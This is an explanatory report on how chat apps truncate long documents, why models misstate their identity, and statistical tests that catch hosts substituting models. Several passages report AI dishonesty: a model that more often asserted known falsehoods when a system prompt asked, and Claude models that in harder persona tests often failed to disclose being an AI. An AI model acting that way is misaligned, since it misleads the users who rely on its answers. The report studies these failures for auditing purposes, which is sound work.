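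The user runs a small business and is ten months into the contract, which costs $3,000 a month. She asks, "Can we leave now without paying a penalty?" Clause 4, on page 5, allows either side to end the contract with 30 days' notice, but clause 31, on page 35, requires a customer who leaves during the first 24 months to pay the remaining monthly fees for that period.

The model receives clause 4 but not clause 31. It answers, "Yes. Clause 4 lets you end the contract with 30 days' notice, and there is no early termination fee." The user checks clause 4 and finds that the model described it correctly, so she becomes more confident in the answer. If she gives notice and leaves a month later, she will owe 13 months of fees, or $39,000.

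The model may have reasoned correctly here, because its answer fits the text it received. The user can check the first half of the answer, about what the contract contains, against one clause. The second half, that something is absent, is reliable only if the model has read the whole document.

Other methods would produce different mistakes. If the app dropped the first eight pages, the model would receive the clause about the fee but not the general right to leave. If it dropped whole messages and the user had pasted the contract as one message, the model would receive only the question and would probably ask for the contract. This loss of text is the largest but also the easiest to notice. A summary might include both clauses or reduce them to "either party may terminate with 30 days' notice". An error message would be inconvenient, but it would tell the user that the document was too long.

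### Limits by plan, app and programming interface

Whether the contract fits depends on the customer's plan and settings. AI Toolbox copied these limits from OpenAI's pages on 9 September for *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026). AI Toolbox sells an add-on that measures how full a ChatGPT conversation is, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

| ChatGPT plan | Window for instant answers (tokens) | Window for reasoning (tokens) |
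|---|---|---|
| Free | 27,000 | Varies |
| Go, Plus and Business | 54,000 | 256,000 |
| Enterprise | 128,000 | 256,000 |
| Pro | 128,000 | 400,000 |

OpenAI estimated that the 54,000-token window could hold about 40 pages of the user's own text. The 39-page contract would barely fit, and a few earlier messages could push part of it out. The estimate for a reasoning model on the same plan was 320 pages. Developers who sent requests directly to GPT-5.6 Sol had a window of 1,050,000 tokens, about four times what a Plus subscriber got with the same model.

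Official figures for context windows can conflict. In June 2026, OpenAI's pricing page listed a window of 27,000 tokens for free users of GPT-5.5 Instant, while an OpenAI help page listed 16,000. The same help page listed 256,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Thinking on all paid plans, while another help page, for Enterprise customers, listed 196,000. One page in each pair may have been out of date, but a customer would not have known which.

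Anthropic's context limits differ between its products. In November 2026, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* listed a window of 500,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in ordinary chat and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, the company's app for office tasks. Claude Code offered up to a million, but users had to select that version of the model, and those on the Pro plan also had to turn on extra paid usage. All of these windows would easily hold the contract, but a user who moved a large collection of documents from chat to Cowork could lose part of it without changing models.

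In 2026, OpenAI cut the default input window for GPT-5.6 in Codex from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens. Developers learned of the cut from a change in Codex's public code.

### Notices about missing text

ChatGPT can show a notice that the context window or the chat's memory is full. In November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* said that users may be able to continue in a new chat with a summary of the old one. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of a passage.

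According to AI Toolbox, though, ChatGPT more often drops the earliest messages silently, and it gives no warning as the context window fills. AI Toolbox wrote this two months before that version of OpenAI's page and gives no counts to support "more often".

Claude automatically summarizes earlier messages for paying users who have turned on code execution. They may see Claude "organizing its thoughts" while this happens. Anthropic also keeps the full history, so details lost in the summary are easier to recover than after simple truncation, provided that Claude looks up the right passage. Codex warns more directly that long conversations and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

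These notices show that a limit has been reached or that a summary has replaced older text, but not which passages the model no longer has. The business owner needs to know that the model did not read pages 32 to 39. The model cannot detect the gap unless the remaining text contains a clue, such as a table of contents that lists clause 31. Because the app's software cuts the file, it could print the omitted page numbers under the answer or insert a marker to show the model that the rest is missing.

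## What users can learn by asking the model or noticing a change

Notices about lost text, switched models or changed settings reach only some of the people affected. The rest can ask the chatbot which model it is, or judge from its answers whether something has changed.

### Where a model gets its name

A language model has no direct access to its own name. When a user asks "Which model are you?", the model predicts a likely answer from the text in its context window and its training, as it does for any other question. If the system prompt contains a name, the model usually repeats it. Otherwise the name may come from examples the developer used to train the model to give its name, or from web pages where other chatbots gave theirs.

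Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page that reproduces an English prompt dated 9 November, contains the line "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." When Opus 5 gives its name in the Claude app, it is probably repeating this line. The same prompt covers people who selected a Fable model but whose requests a safeguard redirected to Opus 5, and for them the line is misleading. The prompt describes these redirections to the model, but the published text does not record whether one happened in a particular conversation. A user who asks "Did you just replace Fable?" may therefore get an accurate account of the policy without learning whether her own request was redirected.

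The prompt includes a passage that the model can quote to confused users, and it names Opus 5 as the replacement. When Fable 5 came out in June, the replacement was Opus 4.8, so Anthropic has since updated the passage. The model's explanation is only as current as the last update. Anthropic also reminds the model that people can switch models partway through a chat, so two different model names in a long conversation can both be correct.

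Turley's promise that ChatGPT would identify the active model "when asked" presumably depends on the same mechanism, with OpenAI's software supplying the right name each time the router picks a model. Smaller deployers may be less careful. If a bookshop's system prompt begins "You are Penny, an assistant built on GPT-5.5", and the shop moves Penny to a cheaper model without editing that line, Penny will still say it is built on GPT-5.5, even though the shop didn't mean to deceive anyone.

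### Models that name the wrong developer

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, stopping at the first mistake. Seven models, or 26 percent, made one. Of the errors, 63 percent concerned who had created the model. The researchers also list earlier cases in which Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 when developers asked it through the programming interface.

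The researchers tested whether the confused models were copies of others by comparing the wording of their answers to unrelated questions. Versions of the same model gave similarly worded answers, but the confused models' answers differed from one another, so the researchers concluded that the models had made the names up. This is good evidence against the suspicion that a company was selling someone else's model under its own brand. But a company might have trained its model partly on ChatGPT's answers, which could pass on the name without making the two models' wording similar.

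The Chinese company iFlytek had faced that suspicion when its model Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. By the time of the study, Spark answered every question about its identity with the same introduction, which named iFlytek. The company had changed the answer, but the new one was no better evidence of the model's origin.

*Just Ask* (2026) found a similar rate among newer models: 11 of 41 named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. These add up to more than 11 because some models named different developers when asked in different ways. According to the paper, these errors probably occur because text from the best-known companies is common in other companies' training data.

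Models are more likely to make mistakes about their identity when asked indirectly. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid the question in stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up as many as three times if the model avoided it. They held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 stated a false identity outright in 82 percent of its conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. Newer versions often did much better. The rate fell from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent for K2.6.

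These rates don't predict what an ordinary user would get, because Krishna and Jain chose indirect questions, reasoning that models do adequately when asked directly. They also reached the models through the reseller OpenRouter, so they had to assume that each endpoint served the model listed.

A model that names its developer correctly may still be unable to identify which of the developer's models it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes 320 trials with four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models gave the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 trials, but never their exact name. Such answers would not have exposed the switches at OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI moved requests between GPT models and Anthropic moved them between Claude models.

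A user might instead paste in an answer from last week and ask the chatbot whether it wrote it. Studies disagree on whether models can recognize their own text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two in which models did so more often than chance and one in which ten models consistently failed. Classifiers built for the purpose attribute text to the right model much more reliably. The paper's own experiments, with twelve models from six companies, found no sign that more capable models describe their own behavior better. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model often says in interviews that it cannot introspect reliably.

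A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of substitution. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color", matched 92 of 96 endpoints to their advertised models. Its sample differs from the one in *Just Ask*, but the two results suggest that wrong names are much more common than substituted models. When a chatbot gives a competitor's name, its training data is a more likely cause than substitution. The right name is hardly more informative, because a seller that substitutes a cheap model can write the expensive one's name into the system prompt.

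### Declining to answer and lying

A chatbot may also have the answer and withhold it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, puts OpenAI's most basic rules first and ranks a deployer's instructions above the user's. In one example, a shop has told its chatbot not to bring up other stores. When a customer asks whether it can sell a competitor's product, the approved reply begins "No, but I can tell you more about our similar products". The reply is true but doesn't reveal the shop's instruction.

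OpenAI's Model Spec has separate rules headed "Do not reveal privileged information" and "Do not lie". According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule against lying was a user-level rule in the February 2025 version. Deployers can override user-level rules with explicit instructions. The spec therefore supports a deployer that wants its prompt kept secret, but a user's protection against being given a false name may depend on the deployer's instructions.

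Anthropic is stricter with deployers. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude decline to share a system prompt or reveal which model a product is built on, but Claude should not deny being Claude or imply that it is another model. A user told "I can't discuss that" learns nothing about the model but isn't misled.

Models do not always meet these standards. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts to assert something it knew was false if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. It could well judge a false product name that way, though the reported honesty tests did not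 cover that case.

### Tests of whether Claude admits to being an AI

Anthropic's rules forbid Claude to deny being an AI, even when a deployer gives it a human persona. To test this for the June system card, Anthropic told Fable 5 to play a named professional, such as a fertility counselor or an asylum lawyer, and stay in character. Some of the system prompts also told it to conceal that it was an AI. A simulated user then asked, usually directly, whether they were talking to a human. Fable 5 told the truth in 99 percent of cases.

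Most recent Claude models do so well on these scenarios that the results no longer distinguish between them, so Anthropic wrote a harder set. The new scenarios had stronger instructions to keep up the persona, and the user rarely asked outright whether they were talking to an AI. Instead, the user might ask the "counselor" to confirm a professional license, agree to meet in person, or recall an earlier conversation that never took place. Fable 5 disclosed that it was an AI in 59 percent of these cases. Mythos Preview did best, at 71 percent, and Opus 4.7 did worst, at 48 percent.

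Anthropic changed both the instructions and the questions, so the two scores don't show how much each change contributed to the drop. It still makes sense for users who want to know to ask explicitly.

Both scores measure how Claude answers when asked whether it is a human or an AI, not whether it would name the right model. A model can answer that question truthfully while being wrong about its version, or while a deployer has told it not to say who made it. The reply "I'm an AI" would not have helped a user who suspected that Opus 4.8 had replaced Fable 5.

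### What users notice

Some users' complaints about changes have turned out to be right. The Codex subscriber who noticed that the program was slow one afternoon then found another model's name in the logs. Other impressions are harder to assess, because people often know or suspect which model they are using before they judge its answers.

In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a ChatGPT user reports choosing GPT-4o and repeatedly seeing a message that GPT-5 had answered. The user found these answers more polished and emotionally flatter. The switches came in creative and emotional conversations, which is consistent with routing by OpenAI's safety router. But the user had seen the message, so their description of the tone is not independent evidence that the model had changed.

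A blind comparison would avoid this problem. A friend could put the same ten questions to both models, remove the names, shuffle each pair of answers and ask the user to label them. Someone who could not tell the models apart would label at least nine pairs correctly only about 1 time in 100. Success would show that the models differ in a way this user can recognize, but not which model is better or which one answered a particular past message.

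Li, Zhuang and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about how they would react to a model that misidentified itself. Misidentification reduced trust more than logical errors or inconsistent answers did, especially among people who relied on the model for study or work. Some respondents suspected plagiarism. The survey shows that users care about a model's identity, but because it described the mistakes to them, it didn't test whether they would notice a switch.

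### Why impressions mislead

Suppose a model gives a good answer to 70 percent of a user's questions. She asks ten on Monday and ten comparable ones on Tuesday, and the service does not change in between. The number of good answers will still vary. On any one day, she has about a 15 percent chance of getting five or fewer. There is about an 11 percent chance that Tuesday's total will be at least three lower than Monday's, such as a fall from eight to five. If 1,000 people did the same, about 110 would see such a fall, and a few might post about it online.

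If the provider really has made the service worse overnight, so that only 60 percent of answers are good, the chance of a fall of three or more rises to 24 percent, only about twice what it is when nothing has changed. There is also a 40 percent chance that Tuesday's total equals or beats Monday's, in which case she would see no reason to complain even though the service had declined.

A user's own habits can change too. A programmer who is pleased with a model may give it harder work. If the model succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones, and the share of hard tasks rises from 20 to 60 percent, the overall success rate falls from 82 to 66 percent. To the programmer, the model seems to have got worse. OpenAI found something similar when it investigated Codex, whose users had been connecting more tools and holding longer sessions.

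Rumors affect which answers people examine closely. After Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits on Fable 5, any odd answer about machine learning could look like sabotage, as Mowshowitz warned. When many people look for faults and compare notes, ordinary mistakes can resemble a pattern.

The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) collected Hacker News posts from early September. Users repeatedly complained that models felt worse than a few months before, and that nobody could prove it because providers change their services without notice. The article picks out the loudest complaints of one week, so it cannot show whether any model had declined. Instead of relying on memory, users can save a few questions with the answers they got, and ask the questions again several times when they suspect a change.

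### Labels, model fields and usage logs

A label under an answer is better evidence than the model's own account, because the software that chose the model can write the label. Labels also let users pool what they find. Soon after Fable 5's launch, Interconnects noted that examples of requests that triggered its visible filters were already spreading online, and that the filters appeared quite sensitive. But when the label and the menu show different models, users can't tell from the screen alone which is right. The user who had selected GPT-4o thought either OpenAI had switched the model or the label was wrong.

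Developers get more detail. A program specifies a model in its request, and the response normally includes a field with a model name. Testers relied on such records for Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The company counted those answers, so its score for Fable 5 is partly a score for Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the fallback answers and one treating every refusal as a failure.

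The model field is only text that a server sends back. An honest provider fills it in after choosing the model, so it shows when a fallback model answered. A reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model can copy the name from the customer's request into the field. The reseller's customer therefore has to trust both the reseller and the provider behind it, and someone using a chat app also has to trust what the deployer displays. Users who can read logs on their own computer, as the Codex subscriber did, don't have to trust the display, but the logs still record only what the server sent.

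Usage logs can reveal the presence of hidden text. Providers bill developers by the token, and *Forty Questions* used the billed totals as evidence that some companies add text to requests for their own models. Suppose a developer sends a message of 12 tokens and the log shows 1,012, then sends one of 112 tokens and the log shows 1,112. The constant difference suggests that about 1,000 tokens of other text accompany each request, but it doesn't reveal what that text contains. Logs can also reveal truncation. If the developer sends 60,000 tokens and the log shows 45,000, at least 15,000 probably never reached the model.

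The provider counts these tokens itself, so it could conceal a long system prompt by leaving it off the bill and paying for the extra computing.

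## Statistical tests of which model is answering

An auditor who does not trust an endpoint's labels or logs can test its answers instead. Different models choose words with different probabilities, so the auditor can usually tell two models apart by comparing enough of their answers to the same prompts. This requires answers from a reference, which is a genuine copy of the model the endpoint claims to serve. The reference may be an open-weight model run on the auditor's own computer or the developer's official endpoint. Researchers have developed such tests mainly to catch hosts and resellers that substitute one model for another.

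### Hypotheses, false alarms and power

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a choice between two hypotheses. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the suspect endpoint. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal for every prompt in the test, and the alternative is that they differ for at least one. The auditor collects answers from both sides and decides whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

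A test raises a false alarm when it rejects the null hypothesis although the endpoint matches the reference. The auditor sets the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5 percent. A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects one, which depends on the size of the difference and the number of answers collected. Most tests produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if P and Q are equal. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the auditor raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

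Many of a test's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. If 10 of 100 endpoints serve a substitute model, and a test flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the others, about 36 percent of its alarms will be false.

A test that detects a difference in the answers also doesn't identify the cause. A host that adds a system prompt or uses a different temperature changes Q even if it runs the weights it advertises.

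### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the named model answers "blue" with probability 0.6 when asked to name a color, and a cheaper substitute does so with probability 0.4. The auditor knows the first figure from earlier testing and asks the suspect endpoint the same question n times. If the endpoint's true probability is p, the share of "blue" answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The auditor needs n to be large enough to make this variation small compared with the difference of 0.2 between the models.

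For a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, the number is approximately

n = (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is the probability under the named model and p₁ the probability at the suspect endpoint. A normal distribution has 5 percent of its values more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, and 20 percent more than 0.842 above it. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, n is about 37. The auditor expects about 22 "blue" answers from the named model and 15 from the substitute, and raises an alarm at 17 or fewer. If the auditor does not know the 0.6 and has to estimate it as well, the test takes about 76 answers from each side.

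Now suppose the host sends only one request in ten to the substitute. The probability of "blue" is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The numerator hardly changes, but the difference in the denominator falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so its square is 100 times smaller and the auditor needs about 3,700 answers. In general, if a host substitutes a share ρ of the requests, the difference is multiplied by ρ and the number of answers needed by 1/ρ². Halving the share of substituted requests therefore quadruples the number of answers needed.

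Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test from questions that ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. They send five questions 50 times each, compute a p-value for each question, and combine the p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 combine to about 0.005, so one revealing question is enough to detect a swap. The method detected the 240 possible full swaps among 16 models at high rates. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they measured.

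An auditor can also use the same data to estimate how often a host substitutes another model. If 55 percent of answers are "blue", the best estimate is that a quarter of the requests went to the substitute, because 55 percent is a quarter of the way from the advertised model's 60 percent to the substitute's 40 percent. This estimate works only if the auditor knows the substitute's usual answers and the host substitutes at the same rate for every question. Miao and colleagues also found that a different system prompt or different sampling settings could trigger an alarm when the model had not changed.

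### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compare longer texts, which lets auditors use prompts from their own work. Their test measures whether answers from the endpoint resemble the reference's answers as closely as the reference's answers resemble each other. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are separate answers from the reference to one prompt, z and z′ are answers from the endpoint to the same prompt, and E is an average over many pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues tried several and got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" agree at three of four positions, for a score of 0.75.

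Suppose that two reference answers agree at 30 percent of positions on average, as do two endpoint answers, while a reference answer and an endpoint answer agree at 26 percent. The discrepancy is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08. To test whether chance could produce this, the auditor can mix the two collections, split them at random 1,000 times, and recalculate the discrepancy for each split. If only 12 splits give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.012, and the auditor flags the difference.

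In the main experiment, models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens each time. With ten continuations per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern). When a model had been trained further on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data, even when the examples were computer code.

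Many services return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. The table shows how often the test detected a difference from Llama 3.1 8B with 250 answers and a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| What the endpoint served | Power |
|---|---|
| A model from another developer (OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini) | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% |
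| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits | 7% |

The last figure is close to useless, since a test that raised alarms at random 5 percent of the time would do almost as well.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The test of Gao and colleagues repeats each prompt, which a dishonest host could notice. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the suspect endpoint only once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so the audit looks like ordinary use. However, the auditor has to run the reference model locally and generate 100 answers to each prompt.

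The auditor then scores every answer by how well the reference model predicts its tokens. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so less predictable answers score higher. If an answer of four tokens has ranks 1, 1, 4 and 1, the logarithms are 0, 0, 1.39 and 0, and the score is about 0.35.

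If 30 of the 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, its position r is 0.30. When the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, every position is equally likely, so 100 prompts should give positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint runs another model, they may cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

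where r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎ are the n positions sorted from lowest to highest. With four prompts, the formula compares them with 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A large ω² gives a small p-value.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power as they raised the share of substituted answers from none to all, then averaged the results. A test that raised alarms at random 5 percent of the time would score 0.05. The rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for three models quantized to 4 bits, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the maximum mean discrepancy test. It scored about 0.9 for hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. At 8 bits, it scored 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral models and 0.13 for a Llama model.

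The ranks are also less sensitive to formatting than the maximum mean discrepancy. One host left out the space at the beginning of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so the test based on the maximum mean discrepancy flagged that host in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged it in 21 percent of trials.

### Identifying a model from its answers

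In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried to identify which of 42 known model versions an application uses. They chose eight questions whose answers differ between models but stay consistent when the same model is given different system prompts. Some are about the model itself, some are harmful requests it should refuse, and some mix languages or make no sense. They trained a small neural network to recognize each model from its answers to all eight.

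Even a wrong answer about a model's identity can help distinguish it from other models. For example, Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi.

LLMmap identified the right model version 95.3 percent of the time with all eight questions and about 90 percent with three. Pasquini and colleagues tested it with system prompts and settings absent from its training data. It was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, which it confused with a modified version of the same model. Another setup stores a signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network. This setup was 81 percent accurate on models left out of the training. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

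A deployer can interfere with these questions by detecting and replacing answers that name a developer or refuse a request. This reduced LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but an attacker who switched to other kinds of question did about as well as before.

### Comparing log probabilities

If a provider returns log probabilities, an auditor can tell the models apart from a single answer instead of many. In the color example, the named model returns a log probability of about −0.51 for "blue" and the substitute about −0.92. If the host substitutes one request in ten, the auditor has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one substituted answer within 22 requests. From the text alone, the auditor would need 3,700 requests for an 80 percent chance of detecting the substitution.

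To use this method on longer answers, the auditor runs the reference model on the same text and compares the two log probabilities for each token. Identical weights should give identical values, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports small differences when the same model ran on different chips or with different versions of the serving software. Requests that a server processes together can also slightly change each other's values. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and the difference produced by quantization may fall within that tolerance.

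Tests that use log probabilities also depend on the provider to return them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. A provider could also return false values.

### The case that software tests are unreliable

Cai and colleagues tested several of these methods against a provider that tries to avoid detection. They found four problems.

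Quantization changes answers too little for many tests to detect. Classifiers trained to tell original models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 answers from each, were right 48 to 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Standard exams also did little to distinguish the versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent.

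A substitution is even harder to detect when only some of the answers come from the other model, as expected from the inverse-square rule. When 20 percent of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the power of the maximum mean discrepancy test fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false-alarm rate.

A dishonest provider can also recognize test questions. It might keep a list of well-known exam questions and phrases such as "What model are you?", send requests that match the list to the genuine model, and send everything else to the substitute. The audit would then find nothing wrong because the genuine model would answer all the auditor's requests.

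Honest services can give different answers even when they run the same weights. Cai and colleagues set models to choose the most likely token every time, which should remove randomness, and sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to local copies. The outputs never matched exactly. A strict test could therefore flag an honest provider, while a looser one could miss a quantized model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) called log probabilities the strongest software evidence of which model is answering, though not accurate enough. The abstract of a later version calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", states that normal variation in production defeats comparisons of log probabilities, and recommends secure hardware instead.

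### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Researchers have since tried to find questions that separate models more sharply and that honest differences in setup hardly affect. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses moderately obscure facts, for which a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. For example, GPT-5.4 repeatedly gave 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The boiling point of water wouldn't distinguish models, because most answer correctly, and if a fact is too obscure, a model may guess differently each time.

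The auditor first asks the reference model to propose obscure numerical facts, such as chromosome counts, drug half-lives and software release years. The auditor then asks about each fact several times under different settings and keeps the questions that get consistent answers. The auditor asks the reference model these questions again to measure how often its answers change. If 4 of 200 answers change, the measured rate is 2 percent. Because the true rate could be higher, the method uses an upper limit for it, which in this case is about 5.7 percent.

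The auditor then sends the same 200 questions to the suspect endpoint. At a disagreement rate of 5.7 percent, chance alone would produce 18 or more different answers less than 5 percent of the time, so the auditor flags the endpoint if at least 18 answers differ. A substitute that disagreed on 40 percent of the questions would give about 80 different answers and be easy to detect. If the substitute handled only one request in ten, however, about 12 answers would differ, and the endpoint would pass.

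Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 commercial models from eight families. It detected all 155 swaps in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class, and raised no alarm in 16 tests of a model against itself. Those 16 tests are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, since a method with a 17 percent rate would still pass all of them about one time in twenty. In September 2026 the researchers added 28 more tests of a model against itself, also without a false alarm. The same calculation for all 44 tests gives a rate of about 7 percent.

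The researchers also changed the system prompt, the temperature and the material supplied with the question, as companies do when they build products on a model. For comparison, they ran four earlier methods, including ZeroPrint, which measures how answers change when a prompt is reworded, and IRIS, which uses patterns in models' answers when they are asked to choose at random.

| Method | False alarms in 30 tests of the genuine model | Swaps detected out of 60 |
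|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |

Fang and colleagues designed KBF and adapted the other methods, so an independent comparison might be less one-sided. Model Equality Testing also worked as Gao and colleagues designed it to, because a new system prompt does change the distribution of answers. But an auditor who wants to know whether the *model* has changed could not use a test that flags nearly every product running the advertised model.

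To detect partial substitution, Fang and colleagues ask the questions twice and compare whole groups of answers. In simulations, this method caught 95 percent of cases when a cheap substitute handled at least 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same price class, the minimum share was 22 to 55 percent.

### Counting answers that do not fit

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few very unusual answers instead of a small shift in the average. This can take many fewer requests than the inverse-square rule predicts, because that rule describes answers that both models give fairly often. Suppose the named model gives a certain kind of answer 0.1 percent of the time and the substitute gives it 50 percent of the time. If the substitute handles one request in ten, 32 requests have an 81 percent chance of producing at least one such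 answer. If the named model handles them all, the chance is about 3 percent.

To find unusual answers, the auditor runs an open-weight reference model over the text that the endpoint returned. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. At each position, the reference also gives the surprisal to expect on average, H, and its variance, σ². The score for an answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²,

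where s is the surprisal of each token that actually appears and the sums run over the whole answer. Scores near 0 are typical of the reference model. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 1 answer in 740 will score above 3.

An honest host using a higher temperature would produce more surprising answers, which could look like substitution. Mei and colleagues therefore choose the temperature, between 0.30 and 1.80, that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This removes a shift that affects all the answers but leaves isolated odd ones. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

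Other honest settings, such as penalties for repetition, can also raise this count. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the reference model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, finds the count that no more than 5 percent of honest batches exceed under each one, and uses the highest of these counts. In one test with short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so the auditor would raise an alarm if at least 8 answers stood out. If a host used another model for 10 percent of the requests, about 20 answers would come from that model.

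Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 commercial endpoints that they had classified as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a short check of their settings. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9 percent. To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from the named model. With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, power was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 cases, and the median was 99 percent. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. When the researchers calibrated the rank test and Model Equality Testing on the same range of honest configurations, neither detected any of the 10 percent substitutions in the main comparison.

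The method had the most trouble detecting a close relative of the named model. When Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, replaced 10 percent of the short answers, power was 33 percent for answers from an outside host and 42 percent for answers from the developer's own platform. With longer answers from the developer's platform, power was close to zero and never exceeded 7 percent, even with 400 requests and 25 percent substitution.

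### Which objections the newer tests answer

The tests from 2026 are the best at handling partial substitution and normal differences between honest services. For a few cents, an auditor now has a good chance of catching a host that sends 10 percent of its requests to a model from another family. A failed audit is still hard to interpret. In *API-TAIL*, one endpoint whose host openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 to 99 percent of its audits, depending on the length of the answers.

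The newer methods mostly do not solve the problem of detecting quantization. Mei and colleagues count 8-bit weights, and in some tests 4-bit weights, as legitimate configurations, so their method is designed not to flag them. This is reasonable when the goal is to detect a different model, but quantization can also matter to customers. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B scored 15 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. A customer who pays for full precision still has no reliable way to detect 8-bit weights from text alone.

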